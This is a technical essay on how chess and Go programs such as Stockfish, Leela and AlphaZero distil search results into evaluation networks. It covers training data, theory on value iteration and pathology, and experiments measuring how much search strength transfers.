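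The resulting change, which JWmer described in June 2021 in *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*, gave Stockfish a new default network that had learned from two of Leela's training runs, T60 and T74, in which networks of different sizes played against themselves. Leela Chess Zero welcomed the change in *The importance of open data* (2021) and pointed out that anyone could use the data under its open licence. The training data for Stockfish 14 combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. According to McMonigle's *NNUE training set generation*, Leela supplied the scores for most of them.

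Another contributor to that thread described a smaller set that the best networks of the time were also trained on. Developers called it the "wrong" set because it collected positions where Stockfish's direct score differed from its searched score. The network can learn the most from a search of such positions. Xu's file list from September 2023 still includes a file named "wrongIsRight".

Leela's networks improved during each run, so the same position could appear with several different scores. Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230425-0617*, removed many of the repeats by reading the files from newest to oldest and keeping the first copy of each position. Xu assumed later scores were generally more accurate.

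By version 18, Stockfish was training on over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. For version 19, Stockfish (2026) reports using hundreds of billions of positions, "all of which have been consistently rescored using a strong Leela net". Rescoring replaces the mixture of old and new scores with scores from a single network.

### Do Leela's scores come from a search?

The scores taken from Leela's self-play games probably come from a search rather than directly from a single pass of Leela's network (one call with no look-ahead). For each position, Leela's data format stores the best move and the move actually played, with an evaluation for each. A single pass gives only one value for the whole position, while a search keeps an average for every move it has tried. Leela's developers do not say where the two evaluations come from, but search averages are the natural explanation.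 They also require no extra computation, because Leela had to search anyway to choose its moves.

The rescored data in Stockfish 19 are harder to interpret because Stockfish's announcement names a strong Leela network but does not specify whether it searched each position or scored it directly. The amount of computation required suggests a direct score or a very short search. If one graphics processor can run a large Leela network 20,000 times a second, a single pass over 200 billion positions would take it about 116 days, while 800 visits per position would take more than 250 years. Many processors could share the work, so this estimate does not rule out a longer search.

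If the scores come from a search, NNUE learns to predict the results of a stronger search, but that search is Leela's, which uses a different method from Stockfish's and a much larger network. If the scores come from a single pass through Leela's network, NNUE learns to predict that network's direct scores, and search contributes only indirectly. Leela's network learned from games in which a search chose the moves, so some of the results of those searches may have influenced its direct scores. In the example of the trapped knight, a Leela search might return +1 while Leela's direct score is still −1. NNUE's training target would then be 0.64 from the search or 0.36 from the single pass.

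Stockfish's own search no longer produces the scores its network learns from. When the network improves, those scores stay the same until Leela improves or the developers change the data. In AlphaZero's training, by contrast, each new network immediately takes part in the searches that produce the next targets. Progress in Stockfish's recent networks is therefore weak evidence that a program can keep improving by learning from its own search, though it is better evidence that a small, fast network can learn much of what a larger one has learned.

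Stockfish can also learn Leela's consistent mistakes. If Leela overrates a certain kind of blocked position, more data from Leela will repeat the error, and rescoring all the positions with one network removes the disagreements between networks that might have exposed it. Game results may not expose it either, because the same network guides both sides in Leela's self-play.

### Training in stages

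Stockfish's developers train a network on one set of data, keep a strong version and continue training it on another set. In August 2021 they used two sets in turn, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021). Xu's recipe of September 2023 had six stages. An epoch is one round of training, by default on 100 million positions. The last column shows the number of plies that training skipped at the start of each game.

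| Stage | Epochs | Final λ | Main data | Plies skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.0 | Stockfish, 5,000 positions per move | none listed |
| 2 | 800 | 0.75 | Mostly Leela | 12 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.725 | Leela | 20 |
| 4 | 800 | 0.7 | Leela | 24 |
| 5 | 960 | 0.7 | Set from an earlier network | 28 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.7 | Set from an earlier network | 28 |

If every stage had run to its end, the network would have processed 476 billion positions, many of them repeatedly. Training began with search scores alone and gave game results more weight in later stages.

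This order resembles Linscott's plan, after the failure with depth 20, to take a good existing network and train it gently on the deeper scores. An earlier recipe by Xu (2023), given in *Dev Builds » 20230606-1917*, used Leela's data from the first stage onwards, so this order does not show that a network must begin with Stockfish's scores.

The listed λ can overstate how much the results counted. In the last stage of that earlier recipe, λ fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.7 over a planned 960 epochs, but Xu chose the network from epoch 559, when λ was still about 0.83. Choosing a network partway through a stage also adds information missing from both the scores and the results. Xu picked strong epochs for the next stage, and the project tested the final choice in tens of thousands of games, much like the 400-game match that AlphaGo Zero used to accept each new network.

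Since version 18, standard recipes have run the stages automatically, so other developers can repeat a training run and change one part of it.

### Leaving out tactical positions

At the end of each line, Stockfish runs a short extra search, called quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is quiet, as Shannon proposed. The network therefore mostly scores quiet positions, and training it on other positions would use part of its capacity for work that the search already does.

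Nodchip's original trainer handled this by running a quiescence search from each training position and adjusting the network on the quiet position it reached. Linscott's group tried skipping positions where the best move was a capture, and found that this worked quite well. Lombardo also left out positions involving a check. These rules would exclude the first section's example, where White's best move takes an undefended knight, a capture the search can find on its own.

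Quiescence search looks only at captures, so it would stop before a quiet move that traps a knight and use the network's score for the current position. Positions like this stay in the training data, and learning from a deeper search can help the network most on them.

Using a network to prepare its own training positions can backfire. Jonathan Kreuzer, another participant in Linscott's thread, had used a network in the quiescence search that prepared its training positions. The search made strange captures because the network overrated them, and training on game results reinforced this error. Kreuzer went back to using an older evaluator to prepare the positions.

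Training leaves out other positions because their results are misleading. Leela, like AlphaGo Zero, plays some moves at random in self-play. If White has a good position but loses after a random blunder, the loss is weak evidence about the position before the blunder. Leela's developer got a somewhat stronger network after setting λ to 0.5 and making less use of the first 50 plies in the last step. Using fewer early positions seemed to help, though the developer had not tested this exhaustively. By default, the converter also saves the evaluation of Leela's best move, so a random blunder does not lower the score of the position where it happened.

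Stockfish's trainer also skips some positions at random, which thins out the near-identical neighbours that led AlphaGo's first value network to memorise results.

### Correcting results with endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase lists the result under perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. The largest tablebases in general use cover seven pieces, including the kings. A program can look up Shannon's f directly for these positions.

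When a training game reaches a position in the tablebase, Leela's conversion tool, the rescorer, replaces the recorded result with the correct one and carries it back to earlier positions. This is separate from the rescoring for Stockfish 19, which replaces the search scores. Xu converted Leela's games from April 2023 with about two terabytes of tablebases. Other files in the recipe seem to have been converted with 16 terabytes, judging by their names.

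Suppose the game with the trapped knight reaches an ending that is a draw with perfect play, but White blunders and loses. With the original result, the target is 0.448 at λ = 0.7. Correcting the result to a draw sets z to 0.5 and raises the target to 0.598. The correction doesn't change the search score, so it would have no effect on the target at λ = 1.

The corrected result is certain only for positions in the tablebase. If White was winning with 20 pieces on the board but spoiled the win before reaching a drawn ending, the tool still marks the earlier position as a draw. A game that ends by checkmate in the middlegame never reaches the tablebase, so its result depends on how well the two players handled the attack.

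## What theory says about copying search into an evaluator

In principle, a program could do without endgame tablebases, because repeated search and training can carry true results back from the end of the game to the beginning. The proof assumes that the evaluator reproduces every training target exactly and that training covers every position. No chess or Go program meets either condition.

### Carrying results back from the end

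Suppose a line of six moves, each the only legal one, ends in a loss for White, worth −1. The evaluator scores all six positions before the end at +0.8 from White's side. In each round, the program searches two plies deep from every position and then trains the evaluator to return the searched scores.

| Plies left | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
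| 6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | +0.8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first round corrects only the last two positions, because only their searches reach the end of the game. With three plies left, the search stops one ply short and returns the old +0.8. Each later round starts from the corrected scores and fixes two more positions, so after three rounds the evaluator scores the whole line correctly without search.

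The argument also works when the players have choices. After k rounds of depth-d search, the evaluator is right about every position from which the game must end within k × d plies. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) gives the one-ply version, called value iteration, which recovers every true value in h rounds if no game lasts longer than h plies. Some chess endings with seven or fewer pieces take over 500 moves to win, according to the blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017), so depth-2 search would need about 500 rounds to carry the result back to the start of one.

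The evaluator's initial scores don't affect the final result, because only Shannon's f agrees with its own search at every position and with the rules at every finished position. Even Samuel's square-counting evaluator would recover once the true results of finished games reached it.

*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for problems with a single decision-maker. In these problems, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1. Training on the values from a depth-h search multiplies the largest error by at most γ^h per round. With γ = 0.99 and a ten-step search, this upper limit on the error falls by about 10% each round.

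Efroni and colleagues also studied a shortcut in which the search only chooses the moves. The evaluator then learns from the next m steps of play plus its own unsearched score for the position reached. The factor becomes γ^m + γ^h, or 1.86 for m = 5, so the largest error can nearly double in one round. They built a four-state problem in which the error grows by exactly this factor.

For AlphaZero's value network, too, search only chooses the moves, but the targets are game results, which contain no unsearched score. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that learning from complete playouts in this way converges if the program looks far enough ahead when it chooses moves.

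### Errors too rare to affect the average

The bounds from Efroni and colleagues limit the largest error at any position, while training reduces the mean squared error over the training positions. Suppose 1 in 10,000 training positions comes from a line like the six-move one. An error of 1.8 on those positions adds 1.8²/10,000, or about 0.0003, to the mean squared error. The mean squared error of AlphaGo's value network on new games was 0.234, about 700 times as large.

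A network has a limited number of weights, and correcting the rare line may make its scores for ordinary positions slightly worse. If its typical error on those positions is 0.100, reducing that to 0.098 lowers the average error by more than fixing the rare line completely. Training to minimize average error may therefore leave the line uncorrected.

The network might still learn to score positions from such lines separately if they had a recognisable feature in common. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, and at this rate about 290,000 of the positions would come from such lines. Learning to score them separately is hardest when they closely resemble common positions for which +0.8 is right.

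The error would barely affect ratings. If games last 100 plies and the line takes up six of them, it appears about once in 600 games, and avoiding the loss would gain about one Elo point against an equal opponent. The line has roughly an even chance of never appearing in a 400-game match like AlphaGo Zero's. But an opponent who knows how to reach it can win with it every game. KataGo's misjudgement of cyclic groups, described in a later section, is a real example.

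### Which positions the data must include

Training on more varied positions is the obvious remedy, but Boige and colleagues point out that a broad, uninformed selection may be mostly irrelevant. Training only on perfect play isn't enough either, as Cui and Du prove with two very small games in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022). In a turn-based version, White plays A or B, and Black replies with X or Y. The table gives White's score, which Black tries to keep low.

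| | A, then X | A, then Y | B, then X | B, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Game 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |

Suppose two games differ only in the result when White plays B and Black replies with X. In game 1, Black would answer B with X, so White should play A. In game 2, X would be a mistake, and White should play B. If the data contain every combination of moves except B followed by X, they include perfect play for both games, but no learning method can determine from them which game it is playing.

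Cui and Du show that the data must cover perfect play by each side against everything the other side might do, and that no weaker condition is enough. Alpha-beta search must also examine these lines of play, even when it tries the best moves first. In a chess game with 40 moves by each side and 30 choices at every turn, there are more than 10^59 such lines, while AlphaZero played only 44 million training games.

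The proof treats every combination of moves as unrelated to the others, whereas a network can generalise from one position to similar ones. The proof also assumes a fixed dataset. A self-play program can discover the missing reply by exploring, though it rarely does once it has settled on other moves.

In *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020), Shah, Somani and colleagues analyse a training loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero's, including how it generalises to new positions. They prove that the scores converge on the true values if exploration reaches enough representative positions, the search brings each position's score closer to the truth, and the learning step extends the improvement to positions outside the data. In the version they work out fully, exploration is random, the search is MCTS, and a new position takes its score from its nearest neighbours in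 the data.

If d continuous numbers describe a position, the number of steps this version needs to reduce the error to ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4). Halving the error takes 64 times as many steps for d = 2 and 16,384 times as many for d = 10. Shah and colleagues prove that no method can improve on 1/ε^(d+2) across all games of this kind. AlphaZero's network learned Go from 21 million games, so it must have used regularities in the game beyond those assumed in these bounds.

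### The highest of several noisy scores

Searching can also introduce errors. Suppose that White has ten moves, all leading to positions with a true value of 0, and that the evaluator's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will average about +0.15, because choosing the maximum favours moves with positive errors.

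*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business and policy decisions. The bias grows with the number of options. For 30 options, about the number of legal moves in a typical chess position, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the bias at around twice the standard deviation, which would be +0.20 here.

In a game, the opponent's choices bias the score in the opposite direction. If Black has ten equal replies to each of White's ten moves, a two-ply search takes the lowest score in each group of replies and then the highest of those ten minimums. The final score averages about −0.07. The bias favours Black because Black chooses among the raw scores, while White chooses among the minimums, which differ less from one another.

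Training on searched scores would build this bias into the evaluator. If the fitting then left new errors of the same size, the bias would be near −0.07 at the start of a second round and near −0.14 at the end. Mixing in game results limits the drift. With a λ of 0.7, as in Stockfish's later training stages, and game results that average zero, the bias would level off at about −0.16.

MCTS reduces the bias by averaging. If it visited White's ten moves equally, the expected error would be zero, but it gives more visits to moves that score well. If the highest-scoring move gets 60% of the visits and the others share the rest equally, the average is about +0.09. Further visits to new positions below that move then reduce the overestimate, unless those positions share the same error.

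Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of the likely true values, giving less weight to noisier estimates. For a game program, this would require knowing how reliable the evaluator is in each position, which is hardest to know in the rare positions that an opponent can exploit.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl analysed artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect called search pathology or lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews this work and extends it to MCTS. An evaluator trained to copy a pathological search would get worse.

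A calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a game has two moves at every turn and no draws, and an evaluator misjudges 10% of won positions and 10% of lost ones, with independent errors. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A one-ply search must judge both of those correctly to recognise the loss, so it fails 19% of the time. Recognising a won position is easier, so the overall error depends on how the wins and losses are arranged. The table gives the percentage of positions that minimax misjudges.

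| Search depth in plies | Results of the two moves unrelated | Results of the two moves always equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 19.3 | 0.3 |

(The middle column assumes that the player to move is winning in 62% of positions, the proportion that stays constant from one ply to the next. The right-hand column assumes 50%.)

Real games are usually closer to the right-hand column. A player who is a queen ahead is still winning after most sensible moves. Nau (1983) and Scheucher and Kaindl (1998) used models in which related positions had similar values, and found that this similarity was enough to eliminate the pathology.

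Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (posted online in 2013) tested a different explanation by running the same program with two evaluators. Deeper search made the program play worse when the evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. Chess is more like the second case, since checkmate can occur at many depths.

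In 2010, Nau and colleagues brought the explanations together and found that the pathology was most pronounced in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between nearby positions and an evaluator that gives few distinct scores. It was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

The right-hand column is too favourable because an evaluator is likely to make the same mistake in similar positions. If all the positions below a move share one error, search misjudges 10% of positions no matter how deep it goes. Similarity between positions protects search from pathology, but it can also keep search from correcting the evaluator.

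Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which they could set the *critical rate*, the probability that an alternative to the correct move gives up a win. They ran a form of MCTS without a policy network for 10 to 100,000 visits, on 500 games per combination of settings. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse moves in every setting they tried. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Deeper alpha-beta search could also lead to worse moves, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above.

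With averaging, this can happen even if the evaluator is perfect. Suppose there are two moves at every turn and the critical rate is 1. One ply below White's winning move, all positions are wins for White, compared with half of those one ply below the losing move. Five plies below, the proportions are 69% and 66%. If a search spreads its visits evenly, the difference between the two moves' average scores therefore shrinks as the search goes deeper, while minimax with the same perfect scores would choose correctly.

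Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that MCTS goes wrong in this way if its exploration constant is large enough to force an even spread of visits. For a search of 100 positions, their bound on the constant is about 330, but much smaller constants also caused trouble in the experiments. AlphaZero's policy network concentrates visits on a few moves, which should reduce the risk.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also used Stockfish searches of up to 20 plies to estimate the critical rate in chess. The rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the sampled positions, meaning that nearly every alternative to a good move changed which side the search favoured. Chess therefore contains many positions with the property that caused the pathology, but they leave open whether MCTS gets worse with more search in real games.

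### Does the search improve the policy?

AlphaZero's policy network learns from visit counts, so the search needs to choose better moves than the network would choose alone. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, define a policy improvement by the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[q(A)] \ge \sum_a \pi(a)q(a)$$

Here A is the move chosen after the search, q(a) is the true value of move a, and π(a) is the probability the network gives to a. The right-hand side is the average value of a move drawn at random according to the network's probabilities.

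A very short search can fail this test. Suppose three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A move drawn at random from these probabilities is worth 0.2 on average. If a search has only two visits and uses them on the two most likely moves, it ends up with a move worth 0. The search is therefore not always "strictly better" than the network, contrary to the introduction to the Eric Jang interview.

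In this example, AlphaZero's selection formula with $c_{\text{puct}}$ = 1 would try the best move on the fourth visit and then keep returning to it. The problem is worse when there are many moves and few visits. A Go player can have up to 362 moves to choose from, including a pass.

Danihelka and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability. If these numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, the move with the highest total is a random draw from the network's probabilities. The search examines the n moves with the highest totals, adds to each total a term that increases with the value it finds for that move, and picks the move with the highest new total. The added term can replace the random draw only with a move of equal or higher value, so the average value of the chosen move cannot fall.

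This guarantee depends on correct values. Suppose the network gives probability 0.9 to a move worth 0, and 0.1 to a move that enters the losing six-move line. Choosing a move at random with these probabilities is worth −0.1 on average. A depth-2 search scores the moves at 0 and +0.8, picks the second and loses, so the search has made the policy much worse. Training on the search's choice would teach the network to enter the losing line more often.

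When the search is long, AlphaZero's visit counts do come close to a standard method of improving a policy. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that the visit shares approximate the probabilities y that maximise

$$\sum_a q(a)y(a)-\beta_N\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{y(a)},\qquad \beta_N=c_{\text{puct}}\frac{\sqrt N}{k+N}$$

In this formula, q(a) is the search's average value for move a, which may be wrong; N is the number of visits; and k is the number of legal moves. The first sum favours moves with high values. The second measures how far y departs from the network's probabilities, and its weight β falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N. For the three-move position in the section on AlphaZero, the exact solution after 800 visits is 0.100, 0.893 and 0.007, almost the same as the visit shares of 0.100, 0.894 and 0.006.

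The approximation is worse for short searches. After the search finds a promising move, it may need many more visits before the counts reflect the discovery, and a move's target never improves if the search never tries that move. Grill and colleagues therefore propose replacing the counts with the exact solution.

### When self-play becomes unexploitable

Even a policy that improves every round may remain vulnerable to opponents unlike itself. A policy is unexploitable if no opponent can do better against it than against perfect play. When both players have such policies, neither can gain by switching, and the pair is called a Nash equilibrium. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go. In poker and other games with hidden information, self-play can cycle and produce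 policies that are easy to exploit.

Such proofs depend on the details of the training method. Naive policy iteration computes the value of every position under both players' current policies, then changes both policies to whatever looks best given those values. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, cite a 1978 proof that this can fail to converge when players move simultaneously. They prove that the method converges exponentially fast if it uses look-ahead to change the policies and gives later rewards less weight. Their result also covers turn-based games.

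In practice, a program trains mostly against its latest version. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that this assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual counterexample, and something similar can happen between imperfect players of a game like checkers. Suppose version 2 of a program beats version 1 with a trap on the left edge, version 3 beats version 2 with a trap on the right, and version 1 beats version 3 with a trap in the centre. If training leads from version 3 back to something like version 1, each new version beats the one before it but is still weak in some part of the board.

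Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the results between programs always split into a part that ratings explain and a part made up of cycles. Suppose that A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 60% against A. Ratings based on average scores predict 53% for A against B, 53% for B against C and 57% for A against C. The remainder is a cycle in which each program does 17 percentage points better than predicted against one opponent and 17 points worse against the other. The three ratings are nearly equal and don't reveal the cycle.

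Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would confine the problem to early training. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a cycle that includes a superhuman program. They trained an adversary that beats KataGo, KataGo is stronger than human professionals, and even amateurs can beat the adversary.

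Training against a mixture of opponents is one way to deal with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues tested two such methods in resource-allocation games full of cycles, and both did much better than ordinary self-play. But they warn that a finite group of opponents can hide a cycle, because a program that seems inferior to all the others may beat one outside the group. Wang and colleagues' adversary, for example, would have looked worthless if tested only against amateurs.

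## Experiments on how much of the search is transferred

Researchers measure how much of a search's strength is transferred to an evaluator in two main ways. They train copies of a program on different targets and have the copies play one another, or they have a network that moves without looking ahead play against the search it was trained on. The results vary widely. In one experiment on the board game Hex, the network became as strong as the search, while AlphaGo Zero's network alone was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than the full program.

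### Learning from the root or from the whole tree

When Samuel's program adjusted its weights, it corrected its score for only one position per search and discarded the values the search had computed for many other positions in its tree. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) tested whether an evaluator learns more from all of these values. The experiments used the chess program Meep, whose evaluator was a weighted sum of 1,812 features. Every version started from small random weights and learned from self-play games with one minute per side plus one second per move.

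| Method | What training corrects after each search | Best Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | 250 |
| TD-Leaf | The end of the expected line, using the next turn's search | 1,068 |
| RootStrap, alpha-beta | The position on the board (the root of the tree) | 1,362 |
| TreeStrap, minimax | Every position in the tree | 1,807 |
| TreeStrap, alpha-beta | Every position in the tree | 2,157 |

The ratings come from about 16,000 games between the versions, with the untrained version set at 250, so they don't measure strength against people. The cleanest comparison is between the two alpha-beta methods, RootStrap and TreeStrap, which had the same evaluator and the same time per game. TreeStrap was rated 795 points higher, which means an expected score of about 99% against RootStrap. It had this lead even though updating the weights for its extra corrections used up thinking time.

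Veness and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of position a search has to score. Positions from real games mostly follow sensible moves, while a search tree also contains many that follow blunders, such as giving away a queen. An evaluator that never trains on such positions can badly overrate them, and minimax may then carry the error up to the root. This is plausible, but TreeStrap also got far more training examples from each game, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

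Learning from the whole tree is harder with alpha-beta because it skips lines, so most positions get only an upper or lower limit on their value. TreeStrap corrects the evaluator only when its score falls outside the limit. In the first section's example, the search stops examining the queen's capture once it finds that Black can keep White's score to −9 or lower. The piece count after the capture is 0, so training lowers the evaluator's score towards −9, but it would leave a score of −12 unchanged. The alpha-beta version had fewer exact values to learn from than the minimax version but was still 350 points stronger, apparently because it searched deeper in the same time.

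Meep also played about 1,000 games on the Internet Chess Club with each of two sets of weights, mostly against people. It was rated between 1,950 and 2,197 with weights learned from self-play, and roughly 150 points higher with weights learned by playing Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength. Meep's search supplied the training targets in both cases, so the difference presumably comes from the positions that a stronger opponent led Meep into.

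Meep's evaluator could only add up features, and *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) notes that earlier work on learning from the whole tree had used only evaluators of this kind. A neural network might gain less from the extra positions, since it generalises better from the ones it has. AlphaZero and Stockfish train almost entirely on positions from games.

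### A network that matched its teacher

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced Expert Iteration, the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, developed independently. All the experiments used 9×9 Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

The experiments began with a single round of distillation. The teacher was an MCTS with no network, which scored positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, 10,000 times per turn. The student was a policy network trained on the search's results for 100,000 positions, each from a different game. One version was trained to predict the move the search chose, and another to predict the share of visits each move received.

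The two versions predicted the teacher's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. Training on visit shares penalizes a network lightly for confusing two moves that the search rated almost equally and heavily for missing one that it rated clearly higher, so the network concentrates on the decisions that matter. How often a student picks its teacher's move is therefore a poor measure of how much of the teacher's strength it has learned.

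Anthony and colleagues then had the network play games, used the search to label 300,000 positions from them, and continued training. This added 120 points. The network, moving without look-ahead, now won 87 of 162 games against the search it had been trained on. With so few games, its true winning rate could be from about 46% to 61%, but it was clearly close to the search in strength.

One call to a network can equal 10,000 random games because the student had learned from 400,000 separate searches, while the teacher started from nothing at every move. The random errors in the results of those searches probably cancelled to some extent. However, Anthony and colleagues report that the Atari network of Guo and others fell well short of its teacher, even with 800,000 searched moves to learn from.

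Putting the network back into the search halved its speed, but the combination won 97% of its games against plain MCTS, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Plain MCTS with twice as many random games won only 56% of its games against the original version, a lead of about 42 points.

When Anthony and colleagues repeated the cycle of search and training, later networks playing without search comfortably beat the searches from earlier in training. Each search was stronger than the last because it used a better network, and each network kept enough of that gain to overtake older searches. Over five runs, this method also learned faster and reached stronger play than policy gradient training from the same starting network.

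The finished program, using search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a specialised Hex program, when both ran 10,000 iterations a move. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds a move, over six times as long as the program's searches took. MoHex 2.0, which was not available for the comparison, is about 250 points stronger than version 1.0 on an 11×11 board.

### How much strength stays in the search

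Silver and colleagues measured the same thing for Go in a tournament at five seconds a move. One entrant was AlphaGo Zero's network without search, which played its most probable move.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
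| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors, but it was 2,130 Elo points below the program it came from. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network would win about one game in 210,000 against that program. Nobody can check this figure directly, and the rating depends on results against programs of intermediate strength.

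Part of the gap comes from how the two sides played. A five-second search is much longer than the searches the network was trained on, which took about 0.4 seconds in AlphaGo Zero's first run. The network player also did not use its value output. It could have scored the position after each legal move with it and chosen the best move, without looking further ahead.

A more basic reason is that AlphaGo Zero's teacher, the search, kept improving. In the first Hex experiment the search stayed the same while the student learned, so the student could catch up. In AlphaGo Zero, any improvement in the network also improves the search, so the student may never close the gap, however well each round of distillation works. The gap of 2,130 points therefore measures what a search can still add to this network, not how much of the earlier searches the network failed to learn.

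### Game results or searched values

The comparisons so far mostly concern which move to play. The value network can be trained on either the result of the game, as in AlphaZero, or the value that the search finds. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to problems with a continuous range of moves, calls the game result unbiased but highly variable. In the earlier example, where the player to move wins 64% of the time, individual results have a standard deviation of 0.96. If the search's value typically differs from the average result by 0.2, it takes about 23 games to estimate that average as precisely from their results.

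Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers (2021) point out in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* that the result is biased too, because a program plays random exploratory moves in training games but not in tournaments, so training results reflect more careless play.

They showed the effect in a one-player game on a corridor of squares. Reaching the far end earns 0.1, but at every step the player can leave the corridor on one side for 0 or on the other for −1. Walking straight ahead is best. But if random exploration sends the player off the −1 side 5% of the time at each of eight steps, trying to reach the end earns about −0.27 on average, so leaving at once for 0 looks better.

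Willemsen and colleagues compared four targets, using 100 visits per move and tables of values instead of a neural network. The last column shows how often in 40,000 training games the program reached a square near the far end.

| Target | Source of the value | Times reached |
|---|---|---|
| Game result | The end of the training game | 14 |
| Root value | Average over the whole search | 43 |
| Best move's value | Average below the most visited move | 106 |
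| Greedy line | Evaluator's score at the end of the most visited line | 540 |

Only the program trained on the greedy line learned to walk straight ahead from every square. Exploration also distorts the search's averages, because a search spends some of its visits on bad moves.

The differences were smaller in two real board games, Connect Four and 6×6 Breakthrough, a pawn-racing game. All three searched targets led to faster learning and stronger final play than the game result, but they performed similarly to one another. In Connect Four, the networks played without search against a plain MCTS with 200 simulations, so the test measured what the networks themselves had learned. Willemsen and colleagues had tuned the exploration settings for the game-result target, which makes the advantage of the searched targets more convincing.

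It is less clear whether the searched value would also outperform game results in a program the size of AlphaZero. The noise in game results matters less over 44 million games than over tens of thousands. AlphaGo Zero also stopped choosing moves at random after the first 30 moves of each game, which removes much of the effect of random mistakes on its results. The searched value would still have the drawback of coming largely from the network's own evaluations.

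Leela's developers considered a compromise in October 2018. Cyanogenoid (2018), in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, discusses earlier tests by developers at Oracle, the software company, who suggested averaging the searched value and the game result. The result would keep the searched value from drifting into nonsense through feedback, and would limit the damage from searches that stop too soon. (In Stockfish's terms this is a λ of 0.5.)

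Cyanogenoid tested distillation itself, using a fixed set of games and no search. The teacher network had 40 blocks of layers and the student had 10. The student reached a policy loss of 1.591 when trained on the games alone and 1.546 when trained with the teacher's outputs as targets. This closed a little under half the gap to the teacher's loss of 1.496, and the student's value predictions also closed about half the gap. A teacher of the same size as the student sped up early learning but did not improve the final result.

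Cyanogenoid concluded that a teacher has to be stronger than its student, and that any network can teach itself because it plays better with an 800-visit search than without one. This is reasonable, but a larger network is a different kind of teacher from a search, and lower prediction loss doesn't always mean stronger play, as Linscott found with Stockfish.

### Trading search for training

If training puts some of a search's work into the network, a better-trained network should need less search to play equally well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search additional training can replace in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using searches of 64 positions, then had 2,800 saved snapshots of them play each other. To measure the trade-off, Jones took snapshots from the 9×9 board and varied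 the search from one position to 512.

With ten times as much computing in training, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much computing during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. At this rate, a program that searches 64 positions per move would need about 34 times as much training to play as well with one call per move to a network of the same size. Training is done once, while a search is repeated at every move, so the exchange can reduce total computing for a program that plays a great many games.

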